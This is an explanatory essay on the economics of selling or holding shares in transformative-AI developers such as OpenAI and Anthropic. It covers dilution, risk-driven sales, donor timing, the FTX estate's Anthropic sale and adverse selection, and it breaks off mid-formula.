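# Why founders and investors sell or keep ownership of transformative AI

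## What is sold when an AI developer sells shares

A share in a company is a claim on its future profits, usually with a vote on who runs it. Developers of advanced AI have sold many billions of dollars' worth of shares. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced $122 billion of funding in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Two months later Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) lists both rounds. In November Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

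Both companies also say they are building something far larger than an ordinary software business. OpenAI's stated aim is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as AI that builds better AI. One would expect an owner who believed this to keep every share.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder is sure a share now selling for $83 will sell for $1,000 in ten years, which would make a company like Anthropic worth about $18 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. If the forecast is right, a founder who sells the share gives up a return of 28% a year to the buyer. Competing buyers who shared the forecast and were satisfied with a return of 10% a year would pay up to about $386. At $83, the founder seems to be selling too cheaply, and buyers must either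 doubt the forecast or have an unusually high required return (the yearly return they must expect before they will hold an asset).

The oddity disappears if the owner is less confident. If the share has a one in five chance of reaching $1,000 and is otherwise worthless, its expected payoff is $200. A share bought at $83 then has an expected return of about 9% a year, which is unremarkable. The puzzle therefore concerns owners who are more confident than the market.

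It is unclear whether Anthropic sold shares because it was short of cash. Mowshowitz calculated in late October, before the listing, that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, but that it had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has used the term transformative AI since 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, complained that most people who encountered this definition pictured something much smaller, perhaps because of talk about a "4th industrial revolution". To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history,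 which the industrial revolution changed far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. This demanding sense of the term, AI capable enough to change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did, is the one that matters for ownership.

Economists have a more technical version. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call AI transformative once it lets capital, meaning machines and computers, replace labour closely enough to drive growth on its own. In their simplest case output is

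Y = AK + BL

where K is the stock of capital, L the fixed supply of labour, B the output of a unit of labour, and A the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Capital multiplies out of its own output and labour does not, so K comes to dwarf L. Growth speeds up, and the share of income that goes to labour, BL/(AK + BL), falls towards zero. A fixed supply of land slows this down without rescuing labour's share: if land takes 5% of income, capital's share rises from 33% to 95%. Wages themselves may rise or fall, depending on details that Trammell and Korinek consider unsettled. But most income would reach people as owners rather than as workers, and that is why it matters who holds the shares.

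Explosive growth is a narrower idea, which *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines as yearly world output above 130% of its highest earlier level. The comparison is with the earlier peak so that a mere rebound from a disaster doesn't count. At 2% a year, roughly today's growth rate, output doubles in about 35 years. At 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade.

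Erdil and Besiroglu's central argument for explosive growth is that investment could produce more AI workers, whereas it cannot produce more human ones. They estimated that hardware with roughly the computing capacity of a human brain cost about $15,000. If software used it as well as the brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could add AI workers quickly enough to pass 30% growth. They take regulation and shortages of energy, land or other inputs seriously as obstacles, and put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Those odds are a judgement, and they acknowledge that they are applying growth models well beyond the data behind them.

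Transformative AI need not mean explosive growth. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's research institute, sets out three scenarios for the economy to 2030. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, output grows by 15% a year, and labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45%. That growth rate is half the usual threshold for explosive growth, but it would still double output every five years. In the modest scenario, AI leaves output in 2030 only 1.6% higher than it would otherwise have been. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so they are not evidence of what Anthropic's owners expect, but they do show how wide a range of outcomes a buyer of the shares has to price.

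### The rights inside a share

An ordinary share gives its owner both cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if someone buys it. Control rights are the power to elect directors and decide what the company does. A company can separate these rights by issuing different classes of stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before listing its shares in the United States, describes one class that elects a majority of the board but has no economic rights, and another, mostly for business partners, that has full economic rights but normally no vote. Contracts can also limit cash-flow rights. For example, OpenAI's investors accepted a cap on their returns of at most one hundred times their investment.

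Shares also differ in who gets paid first. Founders and employees typically hold common shares. Venture capital funds, which invest in young companies in the hope of a few very large successes, typically hold preferred shares, whose owners are paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or shut down. For example, a fund might pay $100 million for preferred shares that amount to 20% of a company, on terms that let it take either its money back or 20% of the sale price. If the company sells for $1 billion, the fund takes its 20%, or $200 million. If the company sells for only $200 million, the fund takes its $100 million back, and the holders of the other 80% share the remaining $100 million.

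Investors pay for this protection, but headline valuations don't account for it. A valuation such as $852 billion comes from a journalist or the company itself multiplying the price somebody paid for one kind of share by the total number of shares. Peterson points out that applying the price of preferred shares to every share can overstate their total value. OpenAI's $852 billion figure adds $122 billion of new funding to a starting valuation of $730 billion, and at least one large buyer at that starting valuation, the Japanese investor SoftBank, was getting preferred shares.

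The company's legal form also affects what a shareholder gets. The board of an ordinary American corporation works to increase value for shareholders. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's commercial arm also became a public benefit corporation in 2025.

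It is doubtful that this binds anyone much. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that courts defer to directors on how to strike the balance and that the wider public has no right to sue over it. Some scholars think the form is nearly redundant because directors of ordinary companies already have wide discretion. For a buyer, this means that the board may lawfully choose a less profitable course and that a lawsuit would probably not stop it.

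### New shares, old shares and dilution

In a primary sale, the company issues new shares and receives the money. The money from a secondary sale goes to the founder, employee or earlier investor who sells existing shares. One offering can include both kinds of sale. According to the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, its offering includes new shares and shares from existing holders, and the company will receive nothing from the existing holders' sales.

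Only the primary sale causes dilution, the fall in existing owners' percentage stakes when a company issues new shares. For example, if a founder owns half of a company worth $100 million, and the company sells investors 2.5 million new shares at $10 each and spends the $25 million on growth, the founder's stake falls from 50% to 40%.

| | Founder's shares | All shares | Founder's percentage | Value of company | Value of founder's stake |
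|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 5 million | 10 million | 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| Just after the sale | 5 million | 12.5 million | 40% | $125 million | $50 million |
| Two years later | 5 million | 12.5 million | 40% | $250 million | $100 million |

On the day of the sale the founder loses ten percentage points and no money, because the company now has $25 million in cash that it lacked the day before. Whether the sale was a good idea depends on something the table leaves out, namely what the company would have become without the cash. Call that value V₀, and the value with the cash V₁. A founder whose company sells a fraction d of its enlarged stock comes out ahead if

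(1 − d) × V₁ > V₀

Here d is 20%, so the money has to make the company over 25% more valuable than it would have been without it. If the company could have reached $220 million without the money, the founder's half would have been worth $110 million, and the sale was a mistake even though the founder's stake doubled in value.

The sale price also affects how much the founder keeps. If buyers had paid only $5 for shares worth $10, the company would have needed to issue 5 million of them to raise the same sum. The founder would then own a third of $125 million, about $41.7 million, and the $8.3 million the founder lost would belong to the new shareholders. An owner who thinks the market underrates AI fears this loss.

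Anthropic's recent history follows the table fairly closely. According to Peterson, Anthropic sold around 7% or 8% of the company in each of its three funding rounds from September 2025 to May 2026. Someone who owned 1% beforehand would have ended with about 0.8%, if Anthropic issued no other new shares. At headline prices, the stake's value would have risen from $1.7 billion to $7.7 billion.

### The parties and what they want

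Founders want wealth, and often a say in how the technology develops. Investors generally want founders to own a large stake, so that both gain when the share price rises. *Why investors want startup founders to own equity* (Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff, 2024) cites a pay consultant's figures, in which male founders whose companies had raised more than $90 million held a median stake of about 6.5%. Mark Zuckerberg still owned 28.2% of Facebook when it filed to go public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an exception. He told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in the company, and the following year investors were pressing him to take some.

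Employees hold shares largely because young companies cannot pay scarce specialists enough in cash. They cannot spend the shares until someone buys them, so secondary sales matter a great deal to them. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff were able to sell shares to the venture firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier. A few months before that, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit had fired Altman, employees had threatened to leave in large numbers, and he had returned within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes much of this to the value of the employees' shares, though the chapter presents its account of their motives as speculation. Whatever their motives, shareholders who are also irreplaceable engineers can clearly do more damage by leaving than by voting.

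Venture investors have less of this leverage and a simpler aim. Because one or two big successes cover the losses from all their failures, they tend to favour risky strategies that a salaried employee or a lender would not.

Cloud and chip suppliers' reasons for buying shares are harder to infer, because they earn money from an AI developer in several ways. When Anthropic listed, Amazon held 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. Amazon had invested about $18 billion, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's services by 2036. Its commitment to Google is about $121 billion. Lichtenberg adds that Amazon and Google both resell Claude for a fee while selling rival models of their own, and that chip companies including Nvidia, AMD and TSMC bought shares alongside the public offering. A supplier can profit from a mediocre investment if the developer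 spends the money on the supplier's products, so the price it pays is weak evidence of what the shares are worth to anyone else.

A nonprofit owner serves a mission instead of shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's commercial business, held shares and rights to shares worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of that sum. To give on the scale of its wealth, it would have to turn shares into cash, and selling them could weaken its control of the company.

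Public shareholders buy in late, at a price that already reflects earlier optimism, and get only the votes that earlier owners have chosen to leave them. Governments mostly own no shares. They tax the profits and write the rules, and in extreme cases they can use expropriation, the taking of private property by seizure, forced transfer or confiscatory tax. They also scrutinize the other parties. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into cloud companies' stakes in AI companies when she led the US Federal Trade Commission, said in November that those stakes create deep conflicts of interest.

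The same sale at the same price can thus suit one of these parties and hurt another, depending on three things. The first is what the seller can do with the money, and whether that is worth more than the growth the seller gives up. The second is what the buyer expects to receive, since AI developers might earn either large or thin profits in a transformed economy. The third is whether the buyer gets a vote, an uncapped claim on profits, or some narrower right.

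## Reasons to sell: computing power, risk and the uses of money now

A founder who is sure that AI will make the company enormously valuable may still be right to sell part of it, if that value depends on what the company buys with the proceeds. Selling a fraction d pays if (1 − d) × V₁ > V₀, where V₁ is the company's value with the money and V₀ its value without it. Put another way, the sale pays if

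V₁ / V₀ > 1 / (1 − d)

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money (Anthropic, 2026), so the new investors' share, d, was 6.7%. For existing owners to break even, the money had to make the company about 7.2% more valuable than it would otherwise have been. This threshold depends only on the price, so it is the same for optimists and pessimists. A founder who expects Anthropic to be worth $18 trillion in ten years with the money gains from the sale if the company would have been worth less than about $16.8 trillion without it.

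The optimist has a reason to prefer borrowing. That founder expects the 6.7% stake to be worth $1.2 trillion in ten years, while a $65 billion loan at 10% interest, with everything due at the end, would cost $169 billion to repay. So when a company sells shares, either its owners are less certain than this or lenders won't supply that much money on such terms. Lenders have good reason to hesitate, because they would share none of the gains if the forecast were right and could lose most of their money if it were wrong. Owners would also have to repay a loan even if growth disappointed, whereas new shareholders would share the loss.

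### Paying for computing power

For an AI developer, V₀ may be low because it has to buy computing power before it earns revenue from it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes Anthropic as ordering capacity well before it expects to use it. Anthropic had committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all on computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. A developer that waited for revenue before ordering might lose both chips and customers to a rival.

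However, Anthropic's finances don't show an immediate shortage. The $131 billion it had before listing would have covered that first year of commitments almost twice. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion. The case for the November offering therefore rests on later years. The offering and the private sale alongside it added about $117 billion, bringing the total to about $248 billion, a little over a quarter of the commitments. Revenue, loans or further share sales will have to supply the rest.

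Some of the $117 billion was not new finance. Zinner explains that Google's $10 billion purchase reduced what Anthropic could later request under an existing agreement by the same amount, and that AMD's $2.5 billion counted towards shares it had already promised to buy as it delivered chips. Anthropic gained earlier and unconditional access to that $12.5 billion. That helps a company with large bills coming, but it is worth less than $12.5 billion of extra funding.

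DeepMind is an early case in which the founders sold the whole company. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, and Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. DeepMind had almost no revenue. Hassabis has said he wanted Google's computing power and to stop spending his time raising money.

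The funding condition has to change here because d is 100% and the sellers keep none of V₁. They gain financially only if the price exceeds V₀, the value of an independent DeepMind. DeepMind's later accounts suggest that independence would have been expensive. In 2019 alone it lost about £477 million, roughly the highest reported purchase price, and its parent wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. But OpenAI, which started in 2015, funded itself by selling stakes and reached a valuation of $852 billion, so an independent DeepMind might have become worth far more than Google paid. Few people in 2014 could have counted on investors to provide that much money. Founders who mainly wanted the research to happen might reasonably have sold anyway, because they would have counted the computing power as part of what they received for the company.

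### Selling to escape risk

A secondary sale brings the company no money, so holders sell for other reasons, usually to reduce their risk. Suppose a founder has $1 billion of other wealth and a stake that has a 10% chance of being worth $1 trillion and is otherwise worth nothing. The stake's expected value is $100 billion.

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which gives a number to each level of wealth. If utility is logarithmic, every doubling of wealth counts the same, so the step from $1 billion to $2 billion is as good as the step from $500 billion to $1,000 billion. In billions of dollars, the founder's expected utility from keeping the stake is

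0.1 × ln(1,001) + 0.9 × ln(1) ≈ 0.69

A guaranteed fortune of about $2 billion gives the same utility, since ln(2) ≈ 0.69. The founder already has $1 billion, so if they must sell all of the stake or none of it, they will accept any price above about $1 billion, which is 1% of the stake's expected value.

Founders who can sell part of a stake do better. The table shows what fraction this founder would sell at different prices.

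| Price offered for the whole stake | Fraction the founder sells | Wealth if the company fails | Wealth if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 80% | $1.8 billion | $200 billion |
| $10 billion | 90% | $10 billion | $110 billion |
| $50 billion | 95% | $48 billion | $102 billion |
| $100 billion | 100% | $101 billion | $101 billion |

The founder sells four fifths of the stake even at a price of one hundredth of its expected value. The founder keeps the last fifth because it still offers a small chance of a vast fortune, and losing it would no longer mean ruin.

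The result depends heavily on the founder's other wealth. The same founder with $100 billion in other assets would want about $27 billion for the whole stake. This is one reason shares move from founders to large investors, for whom a single failure matters less.

Whether to sell also depends on what the owner wants money for. Logarithmic utility describes someone who wants a comfortable life, since the second billion adds little comfort. Someone who wants to fund as much medical research as possible, or to own as much of the future economy as possible, may find the thousandth billion nearly as useful as the first. An owner with such aims would value the stake at its full expected value of $100 billion. If offered $50 billion for it, this owner would refuse to sell any of it and would gladly buy more at that price.

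These two kinds of owner can therefore both gain by trading. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI, gives an example. Annie and Bob will each own 100 units of resources if the economy expands enormously and 10 units if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Bob has logarithmic utility, and Annie cares only about the expected amount. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if the economy expands, and she agrees to give him 8 if it doesn't. Annie's expected holding rises from 55 to 66. Bob's falls from 55 to 44, but he is better off by his own standard, because his new position is as good to him as a certain 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

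A founder who sells shares to a big fund is in Bob's position, but has the advantage that the fund pays immediately. Annie and Bob, by contrast, must trust each other to hand over wealth that neither has yet, and courts may not enforce such a promise.

Forethought also warns that people may make such trades before they understand what they are giving up. When the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares. They sold almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. An AI company's engineers are better informed, but someone who sells because they can't imagine a use for more than $10 million may still regret it if transformative AI creates new things to buy or new causes to support.

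### Deals that must come before the winner is known

Forethought's main example concerns two rivals, the United States and China, though its author thinks the reasoning could also apply to companies. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1 unit. If both have logarithmic utility, each values this gamble as highly as a certain 100 units. An agreement to share would give each of them 5,000, fifty times as much. (A rival whose aims scaled with resources would see no gain, because the gamble's expected value is also about 5,000.)

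The gain depends on neither side knowing who will win. If p is one side's chance of winning, the resources left over after giving each side just enough to make it accept are

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds this comes to 9,800 units, or 98% of the total. It falls to 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 8.8% when it has a 99% chance. In the last case the leader would demand at least 91% of the total, and a leader who was certain to win would have no reason to share.

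A side therefore loses by waiting for information, even if the news might favor it. Suppose the odds are even today and tomorrow's news will move them to 90% for one side or the other. Either way, the gain from a deal drops from 9,800 units to about 6,000. Forethought shows that, from any starting odds, the expected gain can only shrink as the rivals learn more, so they could always find terms today that both prefer to waiting. The difficulty is getting a rival to keep the deal after it has won.

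Shareholders in competing AI developers can get much of this protection through ordinary sales. For example, two founders might each own 10% of their own company, with even odds that either company will be worth $1,000 billion and the other nothing. A founder with $1 billion of other wealth and logarithmic utility values the 10% stake at about $9 billion. If the founders swap half their shares, each is certain to have shares worth $50 billion. Each can get the same result without a contract between them by selling some shares and buying the rival's, or shares in a company that has invested in both. Amazon, for instance, has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

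A founder can still sell after the company has fallen behind, but at a lower price. Owning shares in several AI developers protects only against picking the wrong one. If governments tax away AI profits, or competition removes them, all the shares would fall, so protecting against those risks requires assets outside the industry.

None of these deals requires the two sides to disagree about the odds, though many real sales probably do involve disagreement. For someone who requires a return of 10% a year, a share that will be worth either $1,000 or nothing in ten years is worth $83 today if the chance of success is about 22%. If the owner and the buyer both require that return, but the owner puts the chance at 15% and the buyer puts it at 30%, both expect to gain from a sale at $83, and at least one of them has the odds wrong. Disagreement is therefore a weaker reason for selling than risk,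 because a trade based on risk can still be good for both sides after they share what they know.

### Paying staff, and what staff did when they could sell

Paying staff in shares leaves a company more cash for computing power, but employees may value shares they can't sell at much less than the company gives up. An engineer with $1 million in savings and logarithmic utility, whose shares have an even chance of being worth $10 million or nothing, values them at about $2.3 million, while the company gives up $5 million of expected value. If the company arranges for outside investors to buy the shares for $4 million, the engineer gains and the investors still pay less than the expected value.

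This is a good reason for companies to organise secondary sales, usually as tender offers, in which a buyer offers a set price to many shareholders at once. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*.

In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, current and former staff could sell up to $10.3 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. They sold $6.6 billion, or 64% of the limit. Many of these insiders may have expected the price to rise, but others may have held back because of tax or because they had all the money they needed. The total also doesn't show how many people sold everything they were allowed to.

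OpenAI's staff got another chance to sell shares in August 2026. *IPO前再套现* ("Cashing out again before the IPO"), a Chinese report by 李, puts the sale at about $7 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion, and says OpenAI had planned it by the time of its March funding round. The same news site also described the sale as OpenAI buying back the shares. If so, OpenAI paid staff a sum equal to about 6% of the $122 billion from that round instead of spending it on computing power.

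Someone who sold in October 2025 instead of August 2026 missed a gain of up to 46%. This is based on the $730 billion at which new investors later valued the existing shares. The headline valuations suggest a gain of 70% because the later one also includes the $122 billion those investors put in. A 46% return is large for ten months, but small compared with what people who expect transformative AI might hope for.

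Each of these sales involved only about 1% of OpenAI. When Anthropic (2026) priced its offering in November, existing holders were selling only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares, for about $2 billion. The founder with logarithmic utility would have sold most of their stake at prices like these. Sale limits explain part of the difference, and someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to gamble with the rest. But many holders are probably also more confident than the market, or have aims that scale with resources.

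### Selling to give now or holding to give later

Charity is the clearest example of an aim that might scale with resources. Many people at Anthropic, including its founders, have pledged to give away much of their wealth. People who want to reduce the risks of AI disagree about whether such donors should sell early.

The disagreement comes down to three quantities. Let R be the factor by which the shares will grow in a year, L the factor by which another year of learning will improve the donor's choice of recipients, and G the number of dollars needed next year to do as much good as one dollar today. Waiting is better if

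R × L > G

If a dollar today does as much good as $1.50 next year, and a year of learning makes the donor 20% more effective, the shares must return more than 25% to justify waiting a year to sell.

People who favour selling now mostly argue that G is large. AI shareholders will all become rich at the same time, so money will be plentiful later and the best projects will already have funding. New organisations take years to hire people and gain the trust of officials, and a larger donation later can't make up for the lost time. Opponents of AI regulation also own AI shares, so a boom that doubles a safety donor's budget may double theirs. Finally, the shares will probably do best if AI advances fastest, which would leave the least time for the money to be useful.

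The case for holding starts with R, which has been very high. At headline prices, an existing stake in Anthropic grew to about four and a half times its value between September 2025 and May 2026, even after dilution. To justify selling at the start of that period, a donor needed each dollar to do as much good as $4.50 would eight months later. Some early grants may have met that standard, but it is very high. Nobody could have known the figure in advance, and a donor who expected the price only to double would have used a much lower standard.

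Another reason to hold is that donors may learn more before they give. One donor put money into a donor-advised fund, which can give only to registered charities, and regretted it after deciding that the best opportunities were political ones that such charities cannot pursue. Supporters of early giving reply that donors learn mostly by making grants and watching the results, so waiting teaches them less than they expect. People also dispute whether money is the bottleneck. If large foundations could already spend far more but choose not to, because they lack staff to assess projects or are unwilling to take risks, an extra early dollar may achieve less than the argument for selling implies.

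Donors can also use their shares as a hedge. Forethought describes mission hedging, which means choosing investments that pay most in the futures where money does the most good. A donor who thinks grants will matter most if AI advances quickly might therefore hold AI shares or options. The same logic can be a reason to sell a particular company's shares. An employee who believes Anthropic is the most responsible developer should expect donations to be needed most if a less careful rival takes the lead, when Anthropic's shares would probably be worth less. That employee would do better to sell some of them and buy the rival's.

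The argument about plentiful money later seems the strongest to me of those for early giving, because it applies to donors as a group.

If thousands of holders all wait for the same boom, the last dollars they give will do much less good than the first. The group therefore has a reason to sell and give steadily, which it can do even if some members hold everything for years.

### The FTX estate's sale

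The bankrupt estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had little freedom to wait when it made a very costly early sale of AI shares. Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, put $500 million into Anthropic in late 2021 for 13.5% of the company. FTX collapsed a year later with $8 billion missing from its customers' accounts, and he went to prison for fraud. ABI's *FTX Gets Bankruptcy Court Approval to Sell Shares in AI Startup Anthropic* records that the estate's administrators held about 7.8% of Anthropic by early 2024. A group of customers objected to a sale, but the two sides compromised and the court approved it.

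The administrators first sold 29.5 million shares to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. An Abu Dhabi investor bought 16.6 million of them for $500 million, the same amount FTX had paid for its whole stake. The administrators then sold the remaining 15 million shares for $452 million, or about $30 each, according to Patrick's *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. In total, the estate received $1.34 billion for 44.5 million shares.

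EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* overstates what those shares would have been worth at the November 2026 offer price. It multiplies the 2024 stake of 7.84% by a valuation of $1.5 trillion, ignoring all the shares that Anthropic issued afterwards. Multiplying the estate's 44.5 million shares by the offer price of $83 gives only $3.7 billion, which is almost certainly too low. At $83 a share, a company worth $1.5 trillion has about 18 billion shares, some 32 times as many as the estate's holding implied in 2024. New issues of 7% or 8% at a time can't explain such an increase, so Anthropic must have split its stock, replacing each old share with several new ones.

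Grigera Naón's figure of $35 billion for the stake dates from just before the offering, when the expected price was $70 to $78 a share, and would roughly fit a ten-for-one split. With that split, the estate's holding would have become 445 million shares, or about 2.5% of Anthropic, worth $37 billion at the offer price. Dilution would have cut the estate's percentage stake by about two thirds, but the shares would still have been worth almost 28 times what the estate sold them for.

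Bankman-Fried has complained about the sale, but the administrators had to repay customers. In January 2024 the judge had ruled that each claim was worth what FTX owed on the day it filed for bankruptcy. A creditor with a fixed claim loses if the estate's assets fall short and gains little if they exceed what is owed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an estate owes $10 billion and has $9 billion in cash, plus shares it can sell for $1.3 billion. If it sells the shares, it can pay its creditors in full. Suppose also that the shares have a 10% chance of being worth $37 billion and are otherwise worthless. Their expected value is $3.7 billion, nearly three times the sale price. But if the estate holds them, the creditors' expected payment falls from $10 billion to $9.1 billion, because creditors would receive only $1 billion of the $37 billion. Selling was the sensible choice for people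 in that position, even if they thought the shares were cheap.

The ruling on claims hurt customers much more than the share sale did. Fortune (2024) gives the example of the cryptocurrency SOL, which traded at $16 on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. A customer who had left one SOL with the exchange had a claim to $16, but would have needed around $180 to buy it back in April 2024.

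## Reasons to hold: private knowledge, influence and the limits of what buyers can pay

The administrators of FTX probably knew no more about Anthropic than the people who bought its shares from them, and everyone could see why they had to sell. But when a founder offers shares, buyers know that the founder knows things they don't, so they may take the offer itself as a sign that the shares are overpriced. Economists call this adverse selection, because at any given price the most eager sellers are those who know their goods are worth less.

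### How private knowledge lowers the price

Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984) that adverse selection can stop a good company from selling shares even when it has an excellent use for the money. The theory fits AI developers well because their staff can test a new model before outsiders know what it can do.

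Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has an unreleased model. The company is worth $1,500 billion if the model is good and $500 billion if it is disappointing. Insiders know which is true, but buyers consider the two equally likely. The company could raise $100 billion by selling new shares and spend it on computing power worth $130 billion to the company, a gain of $30 billion whether or not the model is good.

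If buyers expected the company to sell whether or not the model was good, they would value the existing shares at $1,030 billion, and their $100 billion would buy 8.8% of the enlarged company. With a good model, that company would really be worth $1,630 billion. The existing owners' part, in billions of dollars, would be

1,630 × 1,030 / 1,130 ≈ 1,486

Insiders who know that the model is good won't sell, because they would have had $1,500 billion without the sale. Buyers can work this out, so they treat any offer to sell as evidence of a bad model and value the existing shares at only $530 billion. A developer with a bad model accepts that price, which is fair for a bad model, while a developer with a good one doesn't sell and misses a $30 billion gain.

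The result changes if the company needs the money badly enough. In this example, insiders with a good model would sell once $100 billion of computing power was worth about $144 billion to them, as long as buyers expected them to sell. A share sale by a developer that badly needs chips is therefore not much of a warning. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 is harder to interpret, because the company already had enough cash for a year of its commitments. Buyers don't seem to have been suspicious. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the shares sold at $83 and closed their first day of trading at $97.17. At the closing price, Anthropic's new shares would have raised about $13.6 billion more. But a first-day rise only shows what outsiders believed, and they could be wrong about the unreleased models.

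Myers and Majluf concluded that a company should spend its own cash first, then borrow, and issue shares last, because what insiders know affects the value of a loan much less than the value of shares. They also saw a case for selling shares when insiders know little that buyers don't. For an AI developer, that would mean raising money before a big training run rather than after it, while insiders don't yet know how the run will turn out.

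An owner can't easily solve the problem by publishing the evidence, because revealing the details of a technology can erode its value, as Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay with Dwarkesh Patel. Tom Davidson gives an example in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, the company showed a graph of performance against the computing power spent on answering. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier for others to reproduce. A developer can show more to a few large investors in confidence. Trammell expects small investors, who can't inspect the evidence this way, to pay less for the same share.

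### Keeping shares to prove their worth

A founder can also persuade buyers by keeping a large stake. Hayne Leland and David Pyle (1977) analysed this in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*. Their founder dislikes risk, so keeping shares is costly, and it is worth the cost only for someone who knows that the shares are good. In a simple version of their model, buyers who see the founder keep a fraction α of the company infer that it is worth

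V(α) = V₀ + k × (−ln(1 − α) − α)

Here V₀ is the value of the worst company that might be for sale, and k measures how much the founder dislikes this company's risk. Bearing that risk costs the founder the equivalent of k × α²/2. The table uses invented values of $100 billion for V₀ and $1,000 billion for k.

| Fraction the founder keeps | Value that buyers infer | Founder's cost of bearing the risk |
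|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| 20% | $123 billion | $20 billion |
| 50% | $293 billion | $125 billion |
| 80% | $909 billion | $320 billion |

A founder who keeps shares just to make the company look more valuable ends up worse off. If the founder of a $100 billion company keeps half so that buyers think it is worth $293 billion, the other half sells for $147 billion. The retained half is really worth $50 billion. After subtracting $125 billion for the risk, the founder has the equivalent of $72 billion, less than the $100 billion from selling everything. A founder whose company really is worth $293 billion ends up with the equivalent of $168 billion by keeping half, compared with $100 billion from selling everything.

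An honest founder still loses $125 billion to be believed by buyers. Gaining buyers' trust is a reason to keep shares even for a founder who doesn't want to own them.

Keeping shares is a weaker signal of confidence when buyers can think of other reasons for doing so. Existing holders sold a small amount in Anthropic's offering, which could reflect confidence, sale limits or a founder's wish to stay in charge.

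### What control is worth

Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for the gains from running a company that go to its controlling owner and not to its other shareholders. In an ordinary company these might be prestige, jobs for relatives or favourable deals with the owner's other businesses. Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, estimated the size of these benefits from 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries. They compared the price per share the buyer paid for each stake with the market price of the company's shares just afterwards, and put the value of control at 14% of the company's equity on average.

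That average is weak evidence about a founder who expects AI to shape society. Such a founder may care most about which customers the company refuses, how much testing it does before a release, or what values its models have. More money may be a poor substitute for control over these decisions. For example, a founder with $50 billion and logarithmic utility might value control as much as a tenfold increase in wealth. The price of control would then be $450 billion, and it would double if the founder's wealth doubled.

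Anyone who wants to buy the whole company has a further difficulty, because a bidder normally pays every shareholder the same price per share. Let s be the founder's stake, V the value of the company to its shareholders, and B the value that the founder puts on control. If the founder can block the sale, the bidder must offer at least

V + B / s

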